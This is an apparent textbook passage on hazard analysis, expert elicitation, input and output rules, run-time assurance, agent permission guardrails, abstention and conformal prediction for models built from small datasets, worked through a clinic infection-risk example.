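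Teams should also be careful when multiplying the scores. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) points out that the scores are only ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not twice as bad. It compares a failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection with one scored 8, 3 and 8. Both have a priority number of 192, but one more point of severity raises the milder failure's number to 256 and the more severe one's only to 216. The clinic could use the scores to structure a discussion, but it shouldn't choose which risks to tackle based on the product alone.

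FMEA looks for parts that fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. Sensors in the legs reported contact with the ground, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, yet nobody had included it in the software requirements. The software treated the false signals as a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface.

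An STPA of the clinic's system would go through four steps:

1. The team lists losses, such as an untreated infection, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a risk estimate based on an incomplete record. It turns each hazard into a constraint: the system must give no estimate until the record is complete.
2. It draws the control structure, which records who or what can give commands to whom, and what feedback comes back. For the clinic, this includes the software, the nurse, the doctor and the laboratory.
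3. It goes through each command with a checklist. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), the checklist covers commands that a controller omits, gives when it should not, gives too early or too late, or applies for the wrong length of time. At the clinic, the software might flag a patient only after discharge, or stop reassessing a patient after one low estimate.
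4. It asks why each unsafe command might occur. For instance, the laboratory might deliver a result within its agreed hour while the software, also as designed, computes the estimate after 20 minutes. The team then revises the rules and repeats the analysis.

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes that STPA does not focus on how likely a risk is. This is an advantage where data is scarce, because an STPA team can derive its constraints without the occurrence scores that an FMEA team at a new plant would have to guess.

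Leveson and Thomas make a much stronger claim, that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at a lower cost. They developed and teach the method, and their handbook supports the claim mainly by referring to workshop presentations. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reports similar results from applying both methods to the same collision-avoidance system for cars. For systems that contain a trained model, *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that ordinary STPA finds only some of the hazards. It proposes an extended version that also covers how developers build the model. This version finds more hazards but takes longer.

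Time is an obstacle for both methods. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), a researcher who analysed the development of text-to-image models needed 10 to 12 hours for each FMEA or STPA. Hospital staff in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* proposed 19 topics over six months and completed eight analyses. They abandoned seven of the others for lack of time.

Language models can speed up listing hazards. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used one to carry out much of an STPA for an app that recommends hiking trails. It listed 1,159 hazards for less than two dollars, and they merged these into 50. They designed controls for three, then went through the checklist again and found that nothing in their design ensured that anyone would look at the monitoring dashboard regularly, or keep looking after too many notifications. They did not compare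 the list with real incidents, so it's unclear how many of the hazards mattered or how many the model missed. Someone who knows the setting still has to choose which hazards to write rules for.

### Asking experts for numbers

Hazard analysis can show that the clinic needs a limit on blood pressure, but not whether the limit should be 90 or 100. If nobody has measured the right value, developers can ask experts. But people tend to judge an event as likely when examples come easily to mind, so a doctor who saw a dramatic case last week may set the limit too cautiously. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend a formal procedure, training in estimating probabilities, and a diverse panel whose biases partly cancel out. In the Delphi method, which is one such procedure, experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary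 of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers.

An organiser can also test the experts and give more weight to those who do well. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's classical model. An expert gives low, middle and high figures for each unknown quantity. The true value should fall below these figures 5%, 50% and 95% of the time, respectively. The figures divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the true value with probabilities $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$.

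The organiser mixes in $N$ test questions whose answers only he or she knows. At the clinic, these could be facts from the records, such as the share of infected patients who had no fever. If $s_i$ is the share of true answers that landed in interval $i$, the expert's calibration score is

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \geq 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}\right),$$

where $\chi^2_3$ follows a standard statistical distribution, the chi-squared with three degrees of freedom. $C$ is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. The expert's weight is $C$ multiplied by a score for precision, which rewards narrow ranges. Anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen cutoff gets no weight.

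Suppose two doctors answer ten test questions. For the first doctor, 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true answers fall in the four intervals, which gives a calibration score of 0.68. The second doctor is overconfident, with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3. Six true answers therefore fall outside ranges meant to contain nine out of ten, and the calibration score is 0.002. Even with twice the first doctor's precision score, the second would receive only about 0.5% of the total weight.

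Ten questions are also a small sample. An expert whose ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time has a 15% chance of missing at most one of the ten, and so of looking well calibrated. Researchers also disagree about how much this weighting improves on a simple average for questions outside the test. The clinic could calculate both the weighted and simple averages, and investigate if they lead to different limits.

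As records accumulate, Bayesian statistics can combine them with the experts' judgement. Suppose the experts think that 5% of records contain a mistyped value, and the clinic gives this opinion the same weight as 20 checked records, one of them wrong. Staff then check 80 records and find mistyped values in eight. The combined estimate is $(1 + 8)/(20 + 80) = 9\%$. With 800 records instead of 80, the experts' opinion would hardly affect the estimate.

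### Checks on inputs and a declared operating range

An input check can reject a value because it is impossible, in the wrong unit or missing. Impossible values are the easiest to catch. The clinic's limit of 43 °C stops temperatures typed without a decimal point and most Fahrenheit entries, since a normal temperature in Fahrenheit is 98.6.

A range check can miss a wrong unit when both readings are plausible. Laboratories report C-reactive protein, a blood marker that rises with inflammation, in milligrams per litre (mg/L) or milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). A result of 12 mg/dL equals 120 mg/L and suggests a serious infection. If the software reads it as 12 mg/L, the patient looks almost well, and the value passes any sensible range check. The clinic has to store the unit with each value and convert it explicitly, or reject results that arrive without a unit.

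Missing values need a rule because software often fills them in. If the clinic's software replaces a missing C-reactive protein with the average of the training patients, the model receives a typical value instead of a sign that the value is unknown. Epic's advice to ignore early sepsis scores that lack a blood count addresses the same problem. A program can enforce such advice by withholding the score, which is safer than relying on a busy nurse to remember it.

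A declared operating range lists the conditions for which the developers built and tested the model. The clinic's range might cover adults aged 18 to 90 at its original site, with blood values from its current analyser. It would exclude the branch in another city until someone had tested the model there. It would also exclude a nine-year-old, whose record may be correct, so the system should use the fallback rather than ask the nurse to re-enter the age.

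If developers set the operating range to the lowest and highest values in a small training dataset, it will needlessly reject some ordinary patients. With 400 training patients, a new patient from the same population has a 1 in 401 chance of having the highest value of all 401 and the same chance of having the lowest, so the chance of falling outside the range on one input is $2/401$, or 0.5%. With ten unrelated inputs, about 5% of ordinary patients would fall outside on at least one, which is two or three a week. If the range came from only 40 patients, 39% would. A single typing error in the training records could also make the range far too wide.

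Limits based on medical knowledge do not get narrower when the dataset is smaller. But like limits taken from the data, they check one input at a time, so they miss unfamiliar combinations. Experts can write rules for a few suspicious combinations, but ten inputs already form 45 pairs. Statistical methods for detecting unfamiliar data check all the inputs together.

### Constraints on outputs

Experts can often tell the direction of an effect even when they can't tell its size. With everything else equal, a higher C-reactive protein should not lower the estimated risk of infection. This is a monotonic constraint. If $x_j$ is the input in question and $x_{-j}$ stands for all the others, the model $f$ must satisfy

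$$f(x_j', x_{-j}) \geq f(x_j, x_{-j}) \quad \text{whenever } x_j' \geq x_j.$$

In logistic regression, developers can impose the constraint by forbidding a negative weight for that input. Several popular programs for building decision trees can also enforce it during training.

Such constraints help most when training cases are few. Suppose the three training patients with the highest C-reactive protein were all uninfected. A flexible model might then learn that very high values indicate a low risk of infection. Requiring that the estimated risk never fall as C-reactive protein rises prevents this without data from more patients. Testers can also check a finished model for violations by raising one value in a stored record and comparing the estimates before and after. They don't need to know whether the patient was infected.

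The experts have to be right about the direction, though. Either a very high or a very low white blood cell count can accompany a serious infection. A rule that risk must always rise with the count would force the model to underestimate the risk for some very ill patients.

Logic and physics impose other constraints. The risk of an infection within seven days can't be lower than the risk within two days. The output of a chemical process can't weigh more than the material that went in. When a model's prediction breaks such a constraint, sending the case to the fallback is usually safer than replacing the answer with the nearest permitted value. If the clinic's model estimated a risk of 30% within two days and 20% within seven, the software could raise the second figure to 30%, but at least one of the estimates is wrong, and the violation doesn't show which. Recording the violation lets the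 developers investigate it.

### Simplex and run-time assurance

When a model controls a machine, checking each command separately isn't enough, because a series of acceptable commands can lead to a state where an accident is unavoidable. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, addresses this by pairing the untrusted controller with a simple one that engineers can analyse fully. Run-time assurance is the broader term for monitoring a system in operation and handing control to a trusted backup when necessary.

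Consider a trained model that controls the heating of a reactor in a new plant, where the temperature must never exceed 100 °C. The trusted controller turns the heating off and the cooling fully on. Because the reactor stores heat, the temperature can still rise by up to 6 °C after that. The heater can raise it by at most 2 °C a minute. Once a minute, the system does the following:

1. The model proposes a heating level.
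2. The switch calculates the worst result of accepting the proposal until the next check. If the temperature is $T$, it could be $T + 2$ a minute later.
3. The switch asks whether the trusted controller could still keep the reactor safe from there. This requires $T + 2 + 6 \leq 100$, so $T$ must be no higher than 92 °C.
4. If the answer is yes, the model's proposal goes through. Otherwise the trusted controller takes over.
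5. The model regains control only when the temperature is well below the limit, say at 85 °C. Without this margin, control might pass back and forth every minute.

A switch set at 95 °C would act too late, since the temperature could reach 101 °C even if the cooling started at once. The switching limit therefore has to allow for how far the temperature can still rise after the trusted controller takes over. The US Air Force applies the same principle in its F-16 fighters, where the human pilot is treated as the untrusted controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, software takes over and pulls it up.

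The switch works regardless of why the model proposes too much heat, so engineers need no examples of the model's failures. They do need the figures of 2 °C and 6 °C, which they can get from the heater's maximum power and from tests of the cooling system. If the cooling pump wears out and the temperature rises by 10 °C after the switch, the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also depends on a correct thermometer. If the engineers allow for every conceivable weakness, they may have to set the limit so low that the trusted controller runs the plant most of the time.

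The clinic has no such equation for a patient's condition, but the timing of the output check still matters because a nurse can assess a doubtful case only while the patient is in the building. An overnight check would find the same errors as an immediate one, but only after the patients had gone home.

### Permission rules for agents

An AI agent's harmful actions often go through a software tool, such as one that cancels a ticket or orders a drug. Developers can conveniently apply rules at this point because a program can inspect each request before the tool carries it out. In their 2026 study of symbolic guardrails, Hong and colleagues consider six types of rule, using an airline ticketing agent as an example.

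| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| API validation (a check on a tool request) | Before cancelling a ticket, check that it belongs to this customer |
| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool request nor a message to the customer |
| Temporal logic | Block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
| Information flow | Keep other passengers' data from reaching the agent |
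| User confirmation | Have a program, not the model, ask the customer to confirm |
| Response template | Show a fixed summary after a cancellation |

The researchers wanted to know how many safety and security requirements such rules could enforce. They began with 80 agent safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In 61% of these, the designers had stated no requirements, and in another 24% only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Five benchmarks contained general rules precise enough to check, all for agents with a narrow job, where the designers could list in advance what the agent may do.

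The researchers selected two of those five: τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves airline customers, and CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car. They added MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records. MedAgentBench had no safety requirements, so they used language models to write some, partly through an automated STPA. They then judged by hand whether any of the six types could enforce each requirement, and wrote rules for the requirements they considered enforceable.

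Rules could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). They could enforce 42 of 51 for the airline agent, 17 of 18 for the car assistant and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant. Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93. The other five needed temporal logic or information-flow control, which took more work to build.

The 74% applies to requirements that were already fairly precise, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much of a vague goal such as "be safe" could be written as rules. The medical result is the most relevant to the clinic but also the least certain, because no practitioner wrote the requirements. Rules can replace training data only if someone has the knowledge to write them. In the later experiment, ten of the 34 enforceable medical requirements had no rule because the researchers lacked the necessary medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

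The researchers ran agents on the three benchmarks with and without the guardrails to measure the effect on usefulness. The agents' instructions contained all the requirements in both cases, but without guardrails the agents broke at least one enforceable rule in many of the tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
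|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the guardrails on, violations of these rules fell to zero, which was certain in advance because the same program defined violations and blocked them. The main finding is that the agents completed at least as many tasks with the guardrails as without them, though many people expect guardrails to make agents less useful. When a rule blocked a request, the agent received an error message explaining why and could often find a permitted way to finish the task.

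The evidence for an improvement is weaker. τ²-Bench has only 50 tasks, so the gains there amount to six tasks for GPT-4o and one for GPT-5, and either could be due to chance. The gains on the other two benchmarks were statistically clear. But the medical agent completed 64% of its tasks without guardrails when it had the benchmark's original, more general tools, and the difference between that and 67% was not statistically clear. The results therefore suggest that simple rules reduce these agents' performance little, if at all. Whether the rules improve performance probably depends on the tools and the tasks.

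### Unforeseen hazards and plausible errors

The main objection to rules is that people write them only for the hazards they think of. Shebl and colleagues tested this in two English hospitals, where two teams of experienced professionals had carried out an FMEA on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They compared the teams' lists of failures with 22 incidents from the hospitals' reporting system. Nine of the incidents were of types that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. The sample is small and hospital staff don't report everything, so the true share of overlooked failures could be higher or lower. STPA's checklist explicitly includes the case where someone omits a command, which might have brought missed doses to mind.

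The objection is weaker against rules that act close to the harm. The clinic's blood-pressure rule rejects a low estimate for a patient in shock whether the model relied on a shortcut, the software mixed up its codes or a new strain arrived. The developers had to foresee the dangerous answer, but not what would cause it. The reactor's switch has the same advantage. A rule against one cause, such as a temperature in Fahrenheit, does not protect against the others.

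Rules need no training data, and developers can verify them. The first advantage matters most for a new model, which has no record of failures to train a learned guardrail on. The blood-pressure rule has only three kinds of case (below 90, 90 or above, and missing), so the developers can test them all in an afternoon. But verification shows only that the program follows the rule, as the Mars lander's software did when it acted on a false signal.

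Neither point helps with answers that are plausible but wrong. Hong and colleagues could not turn some requirements into rules, including the requirement that an agent should not make up information. A program can check that a dose is within the permitted range, but it needs the prescription to check that the doctor prescribed that dose. The researchers suggest learned guardrails for such requirements.

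The clinic can estimate how many infections both the model and its rules will miss. If the model catches 80% of infections, it misses about one infected patient a week, or four a month. Suppose one of those four has low blood pressure. The rule catches that patient, and the other three go home with a low estimate and ordinary-looking values. Raising the blood pressure limit from 90 to 110 mmHg might catch another, but it would also send many healthy people to the nurse, and a limit high enough to catch every infected patient would make the model unnecessary.

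## Letting the model abstain when it is unsure

In the clinic's example, three infected patients a month still went home despite the rules, because all their values looked ordinary. The model's estimate for some of them may have been just below the alert threshold. A model that can abstain withholds doubtful answers, and a nurse assesses those patients as the fallback. Abstention doesn't require anyone to foresee a particular hazard, but the clinic needs a score that separates doubtful answers from sound ones, and a threshold for that score. Both are hard to get from a few hundred patients.

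### Chow's rule

The standard rule for abstention comes from C. K. Chow, who worked in the 1950s on machines that recognise printed characters. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and abstention costs $d$. If the most probable class has probability $p_{\max}$, answering with that class is wrong with probability $1 - p_{\max}$, so this is also the expected cost of answering. Abstention is cheaper when

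$$d < 1 - p_{\max}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p_{\max} < 1 - d.$$

With $d = 0.1$, the clinic's model should abstain whenever its highest class probability is below 90%, that is, when the risk of infection is between 10% and 90%. For a patient with a 4% risk, the answer "not infected" has an expected loss of 0.04, less than the 0.1 for a review. For a patient with a 30% risk, the same answer has an expected loss of 0.3, so the patient goes to the nurse. With two classes, one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the model should never abstain if $d$ is above 0.5.

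But missing an infection is usually worse than raising a false alert. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) gives a similar example from eye screening, where a missed case of severe retinopathy can cost a patient their sight and a false alert leads only to another examination. Let a missed infection cost $m$ and a false alert $a$. For a patient with risk $p$, "not infected" then has an expected cost of $pm$ and "infected" one of $(1-p)a$. The model should answer

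$$\text{“not infected” if } p < \frac{d}{m}, \qquad \text{“infected” if } p > 1 - \frac{d}{a},$$

and abstain in between. If a missed infection costs 10, a false alert 1 and a review 0.1, the model may clear only patients with a risk below 1%. The patient with the 4% risk now goes to the nurse.

The exact probability doesn't matter as long as it is on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with a threshold of 80%, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. Even so, the rule is optimal only if the true probabilities are known, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls knowing them impossible in practice. The clinic would have particular trouble with the 1% threshold. To confirm with 95% confidence that a group of patients has a risk below 1%, it would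 need 299 patients from that group with no infections, but its calibration set has 100 patients in total.

### Scores that can trigger abstention

The simplest score is **the model's own probability** for its most likely class. Many papers call this the maximum softmax probability, after softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Entropy, another common score, is highest when all classes are equally probable. With only two classes, both scores rank patients' uncertainty in the same order, so the clinic would gain nothing from entropy.

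With little training data, these probabilities are often too extreme. Temperature scaling can make them more realistic on average, but with two classes it doesn't change which patients the model is least sure about. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that, on a standard image dataset, temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate but did not bring the model's abstentions closer to the ideal.

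**Disagreement within an ensemble** is a second source of information. An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task but with, for example, different random starting numbers or different samples of patients. Suppose five models estimate one patient's risk of infection at 5%, 10%, 15%, 45% and 75%, and all estimate another patient's at 30%. The average is 30% for both. When all five agree, it is probably because about three in ten such patients really are infected, and more data would not make the outcome easier to predict. When they disagree, the training data is not enough to determine the patient's risk. Researchers call uncertainty due to chance aleatoric and uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge epistemic.

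But models can also all give the same wrong answer. In the earlier example with a single input, models with weights between 0.8 and 1.2 would all give a probability of infection close to 1 at $x = 20$, even though no training patient had a value near 20.

**The variance of a Gaussian process** does rise away from the data. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that starts with an assumption, the prior, about how much a quantity varies and how similar its values are for similar patients. Each observation reduces the uncertainty nearby. With the most common measure of similarity, one exact observation at distance $r$ from a new patient leaves a variance of

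$$s^2\left(1 - e^{-r^2/\ell^2}\right),$$

where $s^2$ is the prior variance and the length scale $\ell$ determines how fast the similarity fades. With $s = \ell = 1$, the variance is 0 at the observation, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. Farther out it returns to its prior value of 1. The formula for many observations is longer, but its result also returns to the prior value far from all of them.

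Gaussian processes suit small datasets because the calculation is quick for 400 patients and becomes slow only with many thousands. However, the clinic would have to estimate the length scale from those 400 patients. If it used $\ell = 3$ when the right value was 1, the variance at distance 2 would be 0.36 instead of 0.98, and the model would underestimate its uncertainty about an unfamiliar patient.

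**Distance from the training data** needs no model of the outcome at all. One of the scores in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, is the average distance to the five nearest known cases. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how inputs vary together. For two inputs with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, the distance from the average patient is

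$$D = \sqrt{\frac{x_1^2 - 2\rho x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{1 - \rho^2}}.$$

Suppose two blood values usually rise and fall together, with $\rho = 0.8$. A patient whose values are both 2 has a distance of 2.1, but one whose values are 2 and −2 has a distance of 6.3. Separate range checks on each value would accept both patients. With ten inputs, though, the clinic would need to estimate ten averages and 55 variances and covariances. If it estimated these separately for infected patients, it would have data from only 40 of them.

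For images, developers usually measure distances between a network's internal representations instead of between pixels. This can fail through feature collapse, which *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) describes as a network giving a new input the same representation as a known one. The distance between the two is then zero.

### Error against answer rate

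To evaluate a score, developers sort labelled cases from most to least certain. For each possible threshold, they plot the error rate among answered cases against the answer rate. With a useful score, the error rate falls as the model answers fewer cases. The average error over all answer rates summarises the curve, and a lower average is better.

This table gives an invented result for the clinic's 100 calibration patients. The 12 errors in the first row are two missed infections and ten false alerts.

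| Patients answered | Errors | Measured error rate | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 12.0% | 18.7% |
| 90 | 7 | 7.8% | 14.1% |
| 80 | 4 | 5.0% | 11.1% |
| 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 10.1% |
| 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 11.3% |

The last column shows how high the true error rate could plausibly be. For $k$ errors in $n$ answers, it is the rate $U$ at which a model would have only a 5% chance of making so few errors:

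$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} U^i (1-U)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

When the answer rate falls from 80% to 40%, the measured error rate halves, but the upper limit on the true error rate barely changes because fewer answers provide less evidence. The uncertainty about missed infections is even greater. If seven of the 80 answered patients are infected and the model misses one of them, the true share of infections missed could be as high as 52%.

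Suppose the clinic wants to be 95% sure that at most 5% of the model's answers are wrong. If it chose the threshold in advance, it would need 59 calibration patients for whom the model gave an answer, with no errors, or 93 with one error. If it compares 20 thresholds and picks the best, it has to allow for the chance that the best one did well by luck. A simple correction divides the accepted 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the error rate is low enough by the number of thresholds. The clinic would then need 117 answered patients with no errors, which is more than its whole calibration set. With so few patients, the clinic would do better to choose the threshold from costs and staff time before looking at the calibration results.

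### Comparisons of the scores

For years, separate research fields developed such scores and seldom tested them against each other. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared them on six groups of image datasets, using ordinary test images and several kinds of distribution shift. None of the published methods it tested beat the plain softmax probability across the whole range. Distance-based scores did better mainly when the new images were unrelated to the task.

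The differences were large in one medical test on tissue images from hospitals outside the training data. The error averaged over all answer rates was 6.3% with a network's own probability and 9.5% with the Mahalanobis distance. It was 30.4% when the researchers averaged the network's answers over 50 runs, each with some of its units switched off at random. This last method also changes the network's accuracy, so the score may not fully explain the poor result.

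The same study found a silent fault in the usual way of computing the probability. Computers round very high probabilities to exactly 1, so the most confident answers can't be ranked against each other. In one network at the standard 32-bit precision, this reduced the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one from 95% to 86%. Computing with 64 bits solved the problem.

Newer comparisons mostly agree. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) tested many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A single model's probability was highly competitive for abstention, but ensembles were clearly better at recognising images unlike anything in the training data. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested the scores with small calibration sets. The probability ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 92% of the time, compared with 82% for a simple distance. Combining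 the probability with entropy and distance gave 88%, which was worse than using the probability alone.

Gogulapati also looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate below 5%, correcting for having tried 315 rules. With 1,000 calibration images, entropy allowed the model to answer 85% of the test images, and the combination of all three allowed 81%. With 250 calibration images, no threshold on either the distance or this combination could guarantee the limit. The study tested one network, trained on 45,000 images, on one dataset without distribution shift, so the ranking might differ for a model trained on 400 patients.

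A better distance measure may help. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that ordinary distances mostly repeat information already in the probability. Shin and Kim removed the main directions in which the training images vary and measured distance in what remained, using only training images of the predicted class. Combining this distance with the probability did at least as well as the probability alone in 382 of 385 tests with shifted images, though the gains were often small (0.42 and 0.08 percentage points for two versions of the same network). The method uses the distance to the 100th nearest training case in the predicted class, but the clinic has only 40 infected training patients.

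For medical images, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that distance-based scores were better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, while probability-based scores were better at finding the model's errors. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites a medical benchmark under distribution shift in which no score was always best. Image networks are very different from models trained on a small table of patient records, but the clinic could reasonably start with the average probability from a small ensemble and add a separate distance check for unfamiliar patients. It doesn't have the data to test whether a more elaborate score would work better.

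### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

A distance check works only if unfamiliar patients differ in something it measures. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the training classes barely better than chance (an AUC of 0.54), because training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats. The clinic's check could likewise miss a disease that was absent from the training data if it also causes fever and a high C-reactive protein, because its patients would look like ordinary infected ones.

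High uncertainty isn't a reliable sign of unfamiliarity either. A patient whose values fit both outcomes may closely resemble dozens of training patients.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved limits that apply to any detection method. In their setting, a detector learns only from familiar cases and then must sort a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. They call detection learnable if there is some method whose error approaches the lowest possible as the training set grows, whichever possible mixture it faces.

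They showed that this generally fails if familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap. Suppose a combination of blood values is twice as common among patients with an unfamiliar disease as among familiar patients. If one patient in ten has the disease, familiar patients with this combination outnumber unfamiliar ones nine to two, so accepting everyone with the combination causes fewer errors than rejecting them. If half of all patients have the disease, unfamiliar patients with the combination outnumber familiar ones two to one, so rejecting everyone with it is better. The training set is the same in both situations, so no method can learn from it which decision is right.

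Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap, because a finite training set leaves gaps and the unfamiliar cases could be in any of them. Fang and colleagues later proved similar limits for the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

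Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic when unfamiliar cases are far from familiar ones. If every unfamiliar case is more than a known distance $\tau$ from all familiar ones, a detector can accept new cases within $\tau$ of a training case and reject the rest. It then never accepts an unfamiliar case, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. But the clinic doesn't know $\tau$, and it may need an enormous training set. Dividing each of ten inputs into five intervals would give $5^{10}$ combinations, or almost ten million. Many never occur in real patients, but 400 training patients would still leave large gaps among those that do.

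### The cost of human review

If the model answers for 80% of patients, ten of the clinic's 50 weekly patients go to the nurse, which takes two and a half hours a week at 15 minutes per assessment. But a threshold at which the model answers for 80 of 100 calibration patients could have a true answer rate from about 71% to 87%. The nurse might therefore see between 6 and 15 patients in an average week, and more during an outbreak if the new patients are harder to classify. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method that minimises the harm from errors while keeping abstentions below a fixed share. This cap limits the nurse's workload, but in a difficult week the model has to answer more of the doubtful cases.

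Reviewers also make mistakes, and they receive the hardest patients. If the proportions in the calibration set hold, the clinic sees 50 infected patients in ten weeks, and without abstention the model misses ten. With abstention, the model answers for 35 of them and misses five. The nurse assesses the other 15, of whom the model would have caught ten. If the nurse recognises 80% of the 15, three go home untreated, and total missed infections fall from ten to eight. If the nurse recognises only 60%, the total rises to eleven. Abstention reduces missed infections only if the nurse recognises more than two thirds of the 15.

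A nurse who sees the model's low estimate may accept it too readily. The clinic could hide the estimate until the nurse has recorded an independent judgement, though this may take more time. It should also measure how many infections nurses find among these patients, because nurses' success with ordinary patients may not predict how well they do with this group.

The cost of abstention in Chow's rule should include the reviewer's errors. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of the rule in which this cost can vary by case. Suppose the nurse misses 20% of infections, with the same costs as before. For a patient with a 50% risk, a review then costs $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 1.1$, while flagging the patient immediately costs 0.5. If the nurse's errors were left out, the review would appear to cost 0.1, and the rule would send this patient for review.

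### Confident errors on familiar-looking patients

Abstention does not prevent an error when the model assigns its prediction a high probability, the ensemble agrees, and the training data included similar patients. Shortcuts, such as the recorded lactate value, and hidden subgroups can both cause such errors. Infected patients taking a drug that suppresses fever have records like those of healthy patients, so neither a distance measure nor a Gaussian process would mark them as unusual.

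These scores also fail to detect concept shift, because they depend only on the patient's values, the model and the training data. An infected patient whose strain causes little fever gets the same score as a healthy patient with the same values.

Even a shift that changes the inputs can make abstention useless. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of geospatial models, measured how much accuracy improved when the models abstained on their least confident 10% of cases. The gain shrank to zero as the shift became more severe. For the most overconfident models it turned negative, so the remaining answers were less accurate than the full set would have been.

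Making the model abstain more often would not reliably catch these errors, because they can be among its most confident answers. The clinic could also ask the nurse to assess a random sample of the patients for whom the model gives an answer. In the example, the model answers for 400 patients in ten weeks and misses an infection in five of them. A nurse who checked a random tenth of the patients with answers, and recognised every infection, would find a missed one about every 20 weeks.

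## Conformal prediction with few calibration examples

The scores that trigger abstention rank patients by how doubtful the model's answer is, but the clinic can't tell from a ranking how often the model will be wrong. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee. It replaces the single answer with a prediction set, which contains every outcome that the model can't rule out. The developers choose in advance how often the set should contain the true outcome, and the share of cases in which it does is called the coverage. The guarantee holds on average for any model and any size of calibration set, but a clinic with a very small calibration set can get coverage well below the target.

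### The split conformal algorithm

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version, split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration examples apart from the training data. At the clinic, with $n = 100$ calibration patients and an accepted error rate of $\alpha = 0.1$, it works as follows:

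1. The developers score each calibration patient by how badly the model did. The score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the patient's true outcome. An infected patient with an estimated risk of 80% scores 0.2, and an uninfected patient with the same estimate scores 0.8.
2. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and calculate the rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k = \lceil 101 \times 0.9 \rceil = 91$.
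3. The 91st lowest score becomes the threshold. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For each new patient, the software scores both possible outcomes as if each were true. It admits to the prediction set every outcome that scores no higher than the threshold.

For a patient with a 20% risk, "uninfected" scores 0.2 and "infected" scores 0.8, so the set contains only "uninfected". For a patient with a 40% risk, the scores are 0.4 and 0.6, and the set contains both outcomes, so the model has in effect abstained and the patient goes to the nurse.

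The same procedure works for numerical predictions. Engineers at a new plant could score 19 calibration measurements by the absolute error of the model's temperature prediction. For a 90% target, $k = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$. If the 18th smallest error is 1.5 °C, every later prediction gets an interval of 1.5 °C on either side.

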